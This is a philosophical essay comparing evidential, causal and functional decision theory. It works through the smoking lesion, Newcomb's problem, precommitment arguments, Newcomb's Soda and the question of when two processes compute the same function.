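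The defence assumes that the lesion works through desire and that the agent knows her own desires. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz considers challenges to both assumptions. Bas van Fraassen suggested a case in which a gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Arif Ahmed, another defender of EDT, replies that the agent can then choose only whether to try to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. Schwarz accepts this reply but sees no good reason to think that a rational agent must know all her desires. Decision theory requires her to choose what is best relative to her beliefs and desires, and she could do so reliably without knowing what they are.

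Ahmed also suggests that deliberation would reveal the desire, because an agent who is deciding to smoke becomes confident that she will. Schwarz replies that if she is certain she will smoke, she has already made up her mind, and EDT can no longer assign a value to refraining. If she is less than certain, he argues, smoking would still be bad news.

That answer seems right about ordinary people, who may well misjudge what they want. But the agent in the formal model has to be ignorant in a stranger way. If she has the lesion, smoking comes out $200 ahead in her calculation, and if she doesn't, it comes out 80 cents behind. Once she notices which option is ahead, she can tell which utility function she has. The model therefore works only if she can complete the calculation and act on it without learning the result.

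FDT recommends smoking whether or not she is ignorant in this way. If she notices the result, p becomes 1 and smoking comes out $1,000 ahead instead of $200. The problem assumes her ignorance so that EDT gives different advice.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, doubts that the tickle defence explains why nearly everyone thinks the agent should smoke. People may be reasoning causally, and philosophers may have added the defence afterwards to keep causation out of the theory. The suspicion is fair, because the verdict seems obvious on first hearing the story, while the defence took philosophers some ingenuity to find. The defence could still correctly describe what EDT recommends, even if it explains poorly why people agree.

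### Why Yudkowsky and Soares would abandon the problem

Eells objected that a full formal statement shows the problem to be contrived, because the agents have to choose without knowing their own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and add that EDT agents who believe smoking is evidence of the lesion all refrain, whether or not they have the lesion. Smoking and the lesion are therefore uncorrelated in a population of EDT agents, so their belief is false. For the belief to be true, an EDT agent would have to live among people who decide in some other way, and she would have to be unaware of this as well as of her own desires. They conclude that the problem is "badly confused". They discuss it only for its historical significance, recommend that philosophers abandon it, and use XOR blackmail, the termite letter problem, to argue against EDT.

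This is a surprising end for a problem they had used to introduce the line between lesions and predictors. But their complaint concerns what EDT agents could truthfully believe. Among FDT agents the correlation needs no special arrangement, since those with the lesion smoke and the others refrain. *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* makes a related point about EDT: the story is inconsistent if everyone in it follows EDT, but an EDT agent can still use her theory to assess people who may not follow it. The missing arrow concerns what would happen to the lesion if s were different, and that claim can be true even if the story is awkward for EDT.

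Schwarz also repairs the story by having the gene produce a desire so strong that its carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Even EDT agents smoke if they have this gene. Those without it have at most a weak desire to smoke, so they refrain to get the good news. The correlation therefore holds in a population of EDT agents. An agent who lacks the gene but doesn't know it gives up a small pleasure without reducing its risk of cancer.

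Abram Demski (2017), in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, describes robots that calculate with their utility functions but cannot observe them or the calculation. Half of them love smoking and gain 10 from it, while the others lose 1. A hunter destroys every smoke-lover, whether it smokes or not, and every robot values its own destruction at −100. All the robots follow EDT, apart from a small rate of random acts. If the smoke-lovers always smoked, smoking would be strong evidence that a robot will be destroyed, so they would stop. If they smoked only at random, smoking would be no evidence of this, so they would start. They settle at a rate where the expected loss that smoking indicates equals the pleasure it gives. A reader's calculation under the post implies that they smoke one and a half times as often as the other robots. A robot that smokes is then 60% likely to be a smoke-lover, compared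 with about 50% for one that refrains, and the additional 10 percentage points of risk lower its expected utility by 10. Since the other robots smoke only at random, the smoke-lovers almost never smoke, and they gain no safety by abstaining. Demski admits that this is a bad way to design an agent.

Another reader objects that these robots allow that they might be the other type but still value outcomes by their own tastes. The FDT agent does this too, since the term q × $1,000 puts a smoker's value on smoking in the case where she would dislike it. That term is the same on both lines, so it doesn't affect the comparison. But the reader gives a case where the mismatch misleads a CDT agent. Suppose the robots no longer care about being destroyed. Smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover who will be destroyed, −90 to a smoke-lover who won't, and −100 to the other type. Refraining is worth 0 to everyone.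 A smoke-lover following CDT calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and refrains. Yet the hunter destroys every smoke-lover, so this robot would have gained 10 by smoking.

An FDT robot does better here if it uses Yudkowsky and Soares's graph. Setting s to "smoke" affects what the robot does only if it is a smoke-lover, so this setting has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and the robot smokes. A third reader defends CDT's caution by arguing that the robot has no evidence about its type. The FDT robot does not need that evidence, because its choice takes effect only if it is a smoke-lover.

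This example is a reason to keep the lesion's influence on the act in the graph. It is also an exception to the rule that FDT agrees with CDT whenever only the act depends on the agent's decision function. The rule holds for the graph in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, which removes that influence.

### Where the agent's algorithm ends

Gibbard and Harper's renaming turns the agent's predisposition in Newcomb's problem into the lesion. In FDT's graph of Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares replace the predisposition with the decision function, but in the graph of the lesion problem they keep the lesion and add the decision functions beside it. If they had replaced the lesion with the decision function, they would have produced a renamed Newcomb graph, and the FDT agent would refrain. They therefore need a reason to count the predisposition, but not the lesion,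 as part of the agent's algorithm.

It doesn't much matter whether we count her desires as part of the algorithm or as its input. In the first case, the lesion determines which function she runs, and in the second, it determines the function's input. Either way, she supposes that this reasoning, given a love of smoking, leads to a different conclusion, and that supposition doesn't require the lesion to disappear.

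The verdict is less secure if the lesion is part of the machinery that does the reasoning. One test is which correlations would survive if the agent could freely choose her source code. A lesion that was part of the code would not survive that choice, so it would count as dependent. But if an FDT agent holds her machinery fixed and imagines only a different output, the lesion counts as independent. The two tests give the same answer for an artery, which nobody would call part of a program, but they may give different answers for damage to the part of the brain that weighs reasons.

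The 2019 essay that asked why we imagine the forecast changing but not the lesion also proposes that we imagine breaking the more loosely coupled link. It assumes a perfect correlation and a perfect predictor, and it places the lesion outside the core of the brain, which the lesion influences through hormones. We can imagine the hormones never arriving, which contradicts the problem as stated but is physically possible. A mismatch between the brain and the decision is much harder to imagine, unless we add something like a chip that overrules the brain.

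Convention also affects how we see the two cases. If the predictor does not predict, we feel that someone has changed the problem, because predicting is his role in the story. The lesion causes both cancer and smoking, so if it no longer causes one, we still recognise the story by the other.

This is quite convincing as psychology, and it may explain why the two problems feel so different, but it is less convincing as a justification for FDT's line. The agent's brain is not tightly coupled to a distant predictor at all, since we can easily imagine the predictor misreading his notes. Tightness may therefore explain why we keep the link from brain to decision, but the link from brain to forecast has to rely on a convention about what readers are willing to call the same problem, and that convention gives an agent no reason to give up $1,000.

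The formal model also doesn't require the hormones to go missing. The lesion still affects the agent's desires, and we suppose that someone with those desires refrains. In the model, the perfect correlation resulted only from s being "smoke" and r being "refrain", so changing s breaks it.

A lesion might alter the agent's reasoning instead of her desires. Neal describes a world where everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts, but people with the lesion tend to adopt a decision rule that recommends smoking, so there is no tickle to notice. Ahmed thinks such a lesion absurd, because a realistic one would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation, and Eells holds that a common cause cannot affect which rule rational people use. Neal replies that we can stipulate that everyone has heard of the correlation, and that decades of argument over Newcomb's problem show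 that careful people can use a mistaken rule for a long time. A comment on *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* calls the question ill defined, since a lesion that affects reasoning may make some strategies impossible. That is a problem if the lesion prevents the agent from following FDT. If she can follow it, the clerks example still helps. If the lesion installs a way of reasoning but nothing has worked out where that reasoning leads, the lesion gets no arrow, and she should smoke. The case may be different for a predictor who reads the corresponding gene. As a comment on *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* points out, he might know that the gene makes people take two boxes because he has worked through the reasoning it produces, and then the case is no different from Newcomb's problem.

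## The argument from advance commitment

Yudkowsky and Soares have another argument for the line between lesions and predictors, which they credit to Yudkowsky's 2010 paper. It relies only on what a CDT agent would choose, not on decision functions, so it should carry weight with two-boxers who think Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion are the same problem.

### Two offers to a CDT agent

Suppose someone offers a CDT agent two binding commitments. The first takes effect before the predictor makes his forecast and makes her take one box in Newcomb's problem. The second takes effect before any cancer has spread and stops her from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she would eagerly accept the first and reject the second. Without the first commitment she will take both boxes, the predictor will probably foresee this, and she can expect $11,000. With it she can expect $990,000, so she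 would pay up to $979,000 for it. The second would take away a pleasure worth $1,000 without changing her chance of cancer, so she would pay to avoid it.

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. If the agent binds herself to take one box before the forecast, she causes the predictor to fill box B.
2. If she binds herself not to smoke, she does not reduce her chance of cancer.
3. A CDT agent will therefore accept the first commitment and reject the second.
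4. If the two problems were alike in every respect that matters to a decision, she would value the two commitments alike.
5. The problems therefore differ in some respect that matters to a decision.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite a causal decision theorist, Simon Burgess, for the third. They leave the fourth unstated, and it is the weakest. Two situations can call for the same choice now even though different preparations would have helped beforehand. If two drivers have flat tyres on the same road and neither has a spare, they should do the same thing now, even if only one of them could have bought a spare last week. A two-boxer can likewise say that the offers show a difference between two earlier decisions, and that the decisions about boxes and cigarettes are still alike.

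Yudkowsky's case Newcomb's Soda answers the further suspicion that the offers differ only in timing. The agent hears the first offer before the forecast and the second when she already has the lesion or lacks it. In Yudkowsky's case, an experimenter gives each participant one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it later receives $1,000,000. The other creates an unconscious desire for vanilla and earns nothing. Each participant then chooses an ice cream, and those who eat vanilla get an extra $1,000. Among past participants, 90% of those who chose chocolate had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

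The soda plays the part of the lesion, but a participant can commit to a flavour before she drinks it. A CDT agent would commit to vanilla, because her commitment has no effect on which soda she gets. An EDT agent would too, because her choice at that stage is no evidence about the soda, so vanilla is worth $501,000 to her and chocolate $500,000. Once the ice cream is in front of her, she values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she switches to chocolate. CDT and EDT agents therefore agree about advance commitments in both kinds of case (one box in Newcomb's problem and vanilla in the soda case), although they disagree about what to do later. This agreement is a good reason to think that the difference between the cases is real and doesn't depend on a prior view about Newcomb's problem.

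Yudkowsky also tried both problems on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box, and all three chose vanilla, one of them after first saying chocolate. Four people prove very little, but their answers suggest that someone can reach this pair of verdicts without already being committed to FDT.

### A test in causal terms

The argument suggests testing whether something depends on the agent by asking whether an earlier change to her disposition would have changed it. This test has a large advantage over the definitions of subjunctive dependence, because it doesn't require anyone to suppose that a mathematical function returns something it doesn't. Researchers could run it as an experiment by binding a randomly chosen half of a group to take one box, leaving the others free, and seeing whether the predictor fills more boxes for the first half.

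If a predictor models the agent after she commits herself, his forecast will change, so it counts as depending on her decision. A forecast based only on a gene will not change, because her commitment doesn't alter the gene, and a lesion fails the test for the same reason. The test therefore classifies the standard predictor and the standard lesion as FDT requires, without relying on verdicts about what the agent should do.

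But the commitment test does not match FDT's notion of dependence everywhere. If an agent binds herself to cooperate with her psychological twin in the other room, the twin does not thereby become bound, and he will still defect unless he happens to make the same commitment. A CDT agent would refuse this commitment because it would cost her $1,000 whatever the twin does. The twin's choice therefore fails the test, although it best fits Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. They use the twin to explain why the agent should take one box, so they can hardly adopt a test that excludes him.

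### Predictions older than the agent

The test also depends on when the predictor makes his forecast. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which he makes it before the agent is born. No commitment she makes can affect the forecast, so a CDT agent takes both boxes even if she can bind herself, and she gets a thousand dollars.

Meacham uses this case against a defense of CDT. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had suggested that a bad result should not count against a decision theory if only agents who cannot bind themselves suffer it. A causal decision theorist could use this defense in the ordinary Newcomb problem, because a CDT agent with the chance to commit herself in time would get the million, but could not use it in Meacham's version.

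The case is just as much a problem for the commitment test. If we may change only the commitments the agent makes during her life, the old forecast fails the test and is classed with the lesion. But an FDT agent would still take one box if the forecast came from an accurate model of her reasoning.

We could instead apply the test to whatever gave her the disposition. Suppose the predictor worked out her choice from her parents' genes and her upbringing. Different genes might have given her a different disposition, and he would then have made a different forecast, so the forecast would pass the test. But the lesion may now pass too. If it has a genetic cause, different genes might have left her with no lesion, no love of smoking and a much lower chance of cancer. In both cases, one early cause leads to both the disposition and what she cares about.

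A purely causal test therefore has trouble separating a very early predictor from a lesion. The most promising way to separate them is to note, as in the clerks example, that only the predictor had to work out what her reasoning would conclude. That may well be right, but it relies on the non-causal relation that the commitment argument was meant to support independently.

### Choosing the source code

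The source-code criterion of 2020, which counts the correlations that would survive a free choice of the agent's code, looks like the same test, since both ask about an earlier change to the agent. They differ in how much they change, and how early:

| What might depend on her | Binding her this morning changes it | Different code from the start changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by a predictor who examines her this afternoon | Yes | Yes |
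| Forecast from how she acted in similar problems last year | No | Yes |
| Forecast from before her birth | No | Only if the change reaches the facts he used |
| A twin's choice | No | Only if the twin gets the new code too |
| Forecast from a gene | No | Not unless the gene helps to determine the code |
| Lesion | No | Not unless the lesion is part of the code |

The source-code criterion does better in the second row. Someone's past behaviour is often a good guide to how she reasons, and a defender of FDT would probably want a forecast based on it to count as a predictor case. A commitment made this morning cannot change last year's behaviour, but having different code from the start would have changed it.

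However, the criterion is less definite. In several rows the answer depends on what we include in the code and how many copies of it we change. Designers of a computer program could settle both questions by looking at what they were about to install and where. People can't do this because they do not choose their source code, and anyone who did would need some earlier code to choose with. So the criterion is clearest as advice to a designer, but the agent facing the boxes is not in a designer's position.

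A comment under an essay by Will MacAskill proposes a way to apply the designer's answer to the agent. On this proposal, a designer can use CDT to decide which agent to build, and under FDT the right act in any problem is whatever that agent would do. This clearly states how the two questions might connect, but a two-boxer will accept only the claim about which agent to build.

### From the commitment to the act

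Suppose the agent made no commitment and is now standing in front of the boxes. A causal decision theorist can grant that she should have committed in advance to taking one box and still tell her to take both.

Yudkowsky states this reply fairly. People often bind themselves because they expect their preferences to change, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens. The CDT agent expects no such change. She prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 both before the forecast and after it. She wants to commit in order to influence the predictor, which she can no longer do once he has left. Deciding early to take only one box makes her do so and also causes the predictor to fill that box, while deciding late only makes her take one box.

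Yudkowsky answers that an agent who decides on the spot to take one box does just as well as one who committed in advance, since the predictor foresees both, and she doesn't have to pay for a commitment. He also compares the CDT agent's excuse for changing her plan with one an EDT agent could give in Newcomb's Soda. The EDT agent plans to eat vanilla but switches to chocolate after drinking the soda, arguing that her decision is now different *news*. The CDT agent plans to take one box but wants both once the forecast is in place, arguing that her decision now has different *effects*. In both cases, each act leads to the same outcome whether the agent chooses it early or late, so Yudkowsky thinks we should accept both excuses or neither.

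The parallel is clever, but I doubt it would persuade a causal decision theorist, who already holds that effects give an agent reason to act and that news does not. Yudkowsky concedes that the case for judging by outcomes alone is still incomplete, and he does not press the charge against CDT at that stage. He does claim to have shown that the two problems have different structures, and the argument supports that claim.

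Yudkowsky and Soares go further, arguing that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had. They add that real commitments take foresight and money, whereas an FDT agent simply does what she would ideally have committed herself to do.

This principle takes us from the commitment to the act, but many people find its consequences hard to accept. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, so being known in advance as someone who refuses would have helped. Schwarz thinks that someone who is threatened anyway should obviously pay, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He also admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. The principle is a substantial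 claim about rational choice, and the two offers to the CDT agent do not establish it.

### Assessing dispositions and acts separately

In MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher proposes a version of CDT that accepts what the commitment argument shows while still recommending two boxes. A theory can evaluate many kinds of thing, including acts, characters, rules and dispositions. Under "global" CDT, the right one of any kind is the one whose effects have the highest expected utility. Applied to a predictor who has yet to examine the agent, and to a lesion, this gives:

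| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion, for someone who enjoys smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Best disposition to have | Take one box | Smoke |
| Best act when the time comes | Take both boxes | Smoke |

The table shows the difference that Yudkowsky found. In Newcomb's problem, the best disposition leads to an act that is worse than another available one, while in the smoking lesion it doesn't. MacAskill denies that this makes any one thing both rational and irrational, since the disposition is rational and the act it produces is irrational. One can say the same about cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, if other people can tell what sort of person one is.

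The commitment argument does not favour FDT over every form of CDT, and global CDT is an exception. Someone can believe that the difference between predictors and lesions matters, and explain it entirely in causal terms, without concluding that the agent should leave $1,000 behind.

Defenders of FDT reply that something has gone wrong when a theory approves of a disposition but condemns the actions it leads to. In comments on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski argues that the best decision procedures should follow the best policies, and that the best policies should take the best actions. He says that distinguishing carefully between these levels clarifies the demand but does not answer it. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that the correct theory should endorse its own use. A CDT agent who could rewrite herself would stop using CDT for future problems of this kind. Burgess accepts this result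 and holds that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, so does Joyce.

Endorsing itself is an attractive feature in a decision theory, but it is weak evidence for the line between lesion and predictor cases. One reason is that the theory a CDT agent would adopt is not quite FDT. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, she would keep using CDT for any problem already under way. After rewriting herself, she would therefore take one box if the predictor made his forecast after the rewrite and both if he made it before, whereas an FDT agent would ignore the timing.

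CDT can also fail to endorse itself when no predictor has modelled the agent's reasoning. Meacham discusses the example of Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking one more makes her better off, so she takes them all and ends up at −9. She would have done better with a rule that made her stop after a hundred.

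Self-endorsement also doesn't show that a theory is good. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an absurd theory, "alphabetical decision theory", under which an agent chooses whichever option comes first in the alphabet. An agent who follows it and has to choose by name between alphabetical, causal, evidential and functional decision theory will stick with the alphabetical one. They treat self-endorsement as something to expect of a correct theory, not as proof that a theory is correct, and they say that the argument from utility gives the argument from precommitment its force.

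### Which agents get more utility

The argument from utility is that FDT agents do better on average. Suppose that agents of each kind face Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion, and that a fifth of each group has the lesion. If the CDT and FDT agents with the lesion smoke and everyone else refrains, the average payoffs are:

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
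| EDT agents | $990,000 | $794,000 | $1,784,000 |
| CDT agents | $11,000 | $794,200 | $805,200 |
| FDT agents | $990,000 | $794,200 | $1,784,200 |

FDT does better than both rivals, but the comparison assumes that changing people's decision theory changes the predictor's forecasts and not the number of lesions. If the predictor examines people after that change, the comparison applies the commitment test to whole populations. The assumption is reasonable, but it means the table isn't separate evidence that the test matters to the later act.

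A two-boxer would compare only agents who find the same contents in box B. Schwarz concludes that CDT does better if we compare agents who face the same options, but that FDT often does better if we also count the effect of an agent's disposition on which options she gets. The second comparison is about which agent an engineer should build, and Schwarz points out that the engineer has other choices, such as a CDT agent with a vengeful streak, who would also refuse to pay blackmailers because she would rather suffer than give in.

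Schwarz also has a case in which FDT's answer differs from the engineer's. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the son would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children. But changing the son's disposition could not have affected what his father did, so an engineer designing the son would have no reason to make him choose misery. As with the twin, FDT counts a dependence that the commitment test leaves out, and here counting it makes the agent's life worse.

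Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim of FDT's superiority to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. They admit that they cannot define fairness precisely. For instance, if someone punishes everybody who acts as an FDT agent would, FDT agents always lose, although the punisher looks only at what people do. Schwarz adds that a causal decision theorist could call Newcomb's problem unfair, since the payoff depends on what is already in the box. A standard of fairness that excluded the punishment case but included Newcomb's problem would need some justification other than FDT's success under it.

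### The beloved daughter

Yudkowsky and Soares also put the argument from utility more personally. They write that followers of all three theories can agree it would be "great news to hear" that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They argue that it would be strange if a different theory were correct and parents had to hide the textbooks to keep their children from learning it.

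MacAskill replies that the best theory for the daughter depends on what the world is like. He would hope she followed EDT if she might have a gene that causes cancer, and CDT if he somehow knew she didn't have it. A reader objects in the comments that the daughter either has the gene from birth or doesn't, so the theory she later follows can't change that.

Separating *learning* which theory she follows from *choosing* it for her clarifies the disagreement. Suppose the gene works as the lesion does and a fifth of people have it. If the gene doesn't influence which theories people adopt, her parents can't infer anything about her genes from learning that she follows EDT. Learning that she follows FDT is then slightly better news, by the same $200 as in the comparison of smokers above.

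MacAskill's hope would make sense if people with the gene were more likely to adopt theories that recommend smoking. If followers of FDT were more likely than followers of EDT to have the gene, even by just over 0.02 percentage points, it would be better news to learn that she follows EDT. But this would still be no reason to bring her up on EDT, because her upbringing cannot remove the gene. If she has it, following EDT would only deprive her of the pleasure of smoking.

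Yudkowsky and Soares invite this reply by asking what would be good *news*, which is the question an EDT agent asks about her own acts. They would do better to ask which theory a parent should choose for her child. If a predictor will examine the child as an adult, the parent should choose FDT over CDT, by $990,000 to $11,000.

The argument is less helpful if the predictor died before the child was born. Learning that she follows FDT would still be good news, since box B would then probably be full. But choosing FDT for her would not put any money in the box and, on a causal view, would cost her $1,000. A parent who follows FDT could answer that the predictor must have foreseen the child's upbringing too, so his forecast depends on what the parent decides now. This answer assumes that a forecast can depend on a later decision, which the two-boxer denies.

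## When two processes compute the same function

A predictor who died before the agent was born can still satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares's strict definition, which requires only that he computed her decision function. But the definition assumes that there is a fact about which function a brain or a computer computes. If there is no such fact, we cannot distinguish predictors from lesions by whether they compute the same function as the agent.

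### Two calculators

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. Given 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator displays 7336 and the foreign one displays –7336. If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the result, so the two machines compute different functions. But if people in the foreign country write positive numbers with the sign and negative numbers without it, both machines are just adding.

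MacAskill holds that there are just two physical processes here, and no deeper fact about whether they run the same algorithm. He draws the same conclusion about a predictor who simulates the agent. Depending on how the simulation's symbols are read, the predictor ran either her algorithm, in which case she should take one box, or a different one, in which case she should take both. Since the choice of reading is arbitrary, MacAskill argues, FDT gives her no definite advice.

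Philosophers of computation have studied this problem for decades, and it has two parts. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, separate them using an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. The gate emits 7–10 volts if exactly one input is at 7–10 volts, 0–3 volts if both inputs are at 0–3 volts, and 4–6 volts in every other case. What it computes depends on which voltages we group together as "high", and on what we take "high" to mean:

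| Voltages that count as high | Meaning of "high" | What the gate computes |
|---|---|---|
| 4–10 volts | True | OR (true if at least one input is true) |
| 4–10 volts | False | AND (true only if both inputs are true) |
| 7–10 volts | True | Exclusive OR (true if exactly one input is true) |

OR and AND come from the same grouping under two interpretations, while exclusive OR needs a different grouping. People routinely tolerate differences of interpretation. For example, a slide rule physically adds lengths, but the markings on its scales let the user read off a product.

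MacAskill's calculators differ only in how people interpret the display, and this does not matter much for FDT. Suppose the predictor runs his simulation on a foreign machine, which prints a minus sign when the simulated agent takes one box. He knows the convention and fills box B whenever he sees the sign. If box A had held $2,000,000, the simulated agent would have taken both boxes, the machine would have printed no sign, and the predictor would have left box B empty. What he puts in box B would depend on the agent's reasoning in the same way even if someone else read the printout the other way round. The strict definition does need a small change, so that it requires the same function only up to a relabelling of the outputs.

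### If any mapping will do

The choice of grouping is a bigger problem, because there are so many ways to group a system's physical states. On the simplest account of physical computation, a system performs a computation if some mapping from its physical states to the computation's states makes the physical changes match the computational steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) explains that this account counts far too many things as computation.

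Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) illustrates the argument with a rock and a machine that alternates between states A and B. Radiation from its surroundings keeps changing the rock, so its complete physical state never repeats. We can therefore label the states it passes through between 12:00 and 12:07, using A for those in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes and B for the others. Under this labelling, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine would. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him could be implementing WordStar, a word processor.

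FDT would then get the smoking lesion wrong as well. In the formal model, everyone with the lesion smokes and everyone without it refrains. If we map a diseased artery to "smoke" and a healthy one to "refrain", the state of the artery always matches the conclusion of the agent's reasoning. If any mapping counts, her artery computes her decision function. An FDT agent would have to draw an arrow from the function to the lesion, and she would refrain.

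### Restrictions on the mapping

Chalmers replies that Putnam's rock mirrors only what the machine did on one occasion. To implement a machine, a system must also be one that *would* have made the right transitions from other states or with other inputs. If a cloud had passed over the rock at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that has no label. A working calculator would have given the right answers even to sums that nobody keyed in.

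This requirement excludes the lesion. If the agent had learned that smoking itself causes cancer, her reasoning would have led her to refrain, but the artery would have been in the same state. A predictor who runs an accurate simulation meets the requirement, as the $2,000,000 case shows, provided he gives the simulation the same facts the agent has. Each of these tests changes the function's *input*. Nobody has to suppose that the function returns a different output from the one it actually returns for a given input, so the tests involve no counterpossibles. They also don't mention what the agent ought to do. This is probably the best support that the philosophy of computation offers for FDT's line.

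The counterfactual requirement does not fully determine a system's internal workings, as Chalmers admits. One machine might output zero whatever number it receives, while another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs zero anyway. If we add a dial and a record of all past inputs to the first machine, it meets the formal conditions for implementing the second. Chalmers therefore adds that a computation's states have parts, and that each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. A fake implementation of a computation with three parts would then have to triple in size at every step, and would be larger than the universe within a few hundred steps.

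FDT may not need this refinement. Both machines pair every input with zero, so they compute the same function by different methods. FDT also doesn't need each process to compute only one thing. Chalmers accepts that most systems implement several computations at once, but holds that whether a system implements a particular one is an objective matter. To decide whether to draw an arrow, an FDT agent has to know whether the predictor computes her function, but what else he computes doesn't matter.

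In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) rejects the appeal to counterfactuals and makes a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a finite period, every open system implements the *trace* of a program's run, meaning the series of states the program goes through on that occasion. Even if a trace were enough for some purposes, it would not be enough for choosing, because an agent weighing two options needs to know what would happen under each, and the trace of one run does not contain that information.

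### The US economy

MacAskill makes the same point with a larger example. Suppose the process underlying some part of the US economy is isomorphic to the FDT algorithm, meaning it has the same structure. If the algorithm returned something different, that part of the economy would be different too. An agent facing two boxes would then have to consider how taking one of them affects the economy, which MacAskill regards as clearly irrelevant to her choice.

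Whether the standard restrictions exclude this example depends on how deep the match goes:

| Restriction on the mapping | Economy that happened to match her reasoning once | Economy with the same causal organisation as her reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Counts | Counts |
| Causal: each state must bring about the next | May count | Counts |
| Counterfactual: it must also respond correctly to other inputs | Excluded | Counts |
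| Mechanistic: it must have the function of computing | Excluded | Excluded |

A purely causal restriction is too weak to exclude the accidental match, because last month's prices help cause this month's. The counterfactual restriction does exclude it, because if box A had held $2,000,000, the agent would have reasoned her way to taking both boxes, but the economy would have behaved the same.

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account excludes both versions. On this account, a system can compute only if its parts have the function of processing symbols or similar items according to a rule, which includes calculators but presumably not economies. But the restriction may exclude too much for FDT's purposes. As Papayannopoulos and colleagues note, philosophers often explain a system's goal by its design, use or evolutionary history. If an exact duplicate of the agent formed by chance, it would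 have no such history, so on a historical view it would compute nothing. Yet if the agent has reason to cooperate with a twin, she surely has the same reason to cooperate with this duplicate.

Piccinini and Neal Anderson give a different restriction in a more recent book, *The Physical Signature of Computation*. According to Kersten's (2026) review, they require a system's physical states to carry as much information about the course of the computation as the computational states do. They use this to reject constructions like Putnam's, which assign the labels afterwards.

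If part of the economy really did have the same causal organisation as the agent's reasoning and received the same inputs, it would no longer be obvious that she should ignore it. That part of the economy would be her psychological twin, and someone who accepts FDT's argument about twins has no good reason to reject this one because it is made of markets. MacAskill's example seems absurd mainly because we imagine a coincidental match, which the counterfactual restriction already rules out.

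The agent might still worry that such a process exists without her knowing about it. But if she has no idea whether "one box" would go with a boom or a slump, the expected effect on the economy is the same for both options, so it doesn't affect how they compare.

### Near-copies

So far the predictor's simulation has matched the agent's reasoning exactly, but real predictors and twins are rarely exact matches. This raises the problem of granularity, or how finely we should describe the function that two systems are supposed to share.

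Yudkowsky and Soares's formula describes the agent's computation very finely, because the name of the variable FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) includes all the agent's probabilities. In their examples P covers only a few facts about the boxes, but they say that a real agent's model would have variables for each of her beliefs. Suppose she believes that her door is green, while her twin believes that his is white. Their probabilities differ, so FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) is a different variable for each of them.

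The agent and her twin both run FDT, but on different inputs. Similarly, two calculators might both compute addition, one adding 6288 and 1048 and the other adding 6288 and 1049. Their answers are separate facts of arithmetic, and supposing that the first is different doesn't determine what to suppose about the second. The formula still allows an arrow between the agent's variable and her twin's, but the strict definition no longer gives a reason to draw one. *Cheating Death in Damascus* says the agent controls her twin's output "because those are the same algorithm", but that explanation fails when the doors are different.

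To avoid a description so fine that she has no twins, we could say that her decision function takes only the table of payoffs as input and ignores the doors. She and her twin then compute the same function on the same input. However, there is no natural point at which to stop making the description coarser. At the extreme, we could specify only that the function returns "cooperate" for this problem. Everyone who cooperates here would then compute that function and count as her twin, including someone who decided by tossing a coin.

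The blogger Bentham's Bulldog presses this objection in *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. Suppose the other player is your brother, or an almost exact copy of you, or you are Claude Opus 4.6 and the other player is the next version, Claude Opus 4.7. If your function had returned something different, would the other player's have done so too? Answering this requires a measure of similarity between algorithms, which FDT still lacks. The measure can't rely on irrelevant features, such as whether two people make similar jokes, or on how well their final decisions correlate, because a gene can correlate with a decision just as well. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it's obvious that no privileged measure remains.

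That conclusion is too strong for some near-copies. Two chess programs might differ only in how they play endgames. They compute the same function for any decision about an opening move, and we can establish this by testing them on many positions, without checking how often they win or lose together. So two agents might be similar enough for one decision but not for another. The colour of a door doesn't matter for the same reason, since changing it would not change what either twin does.

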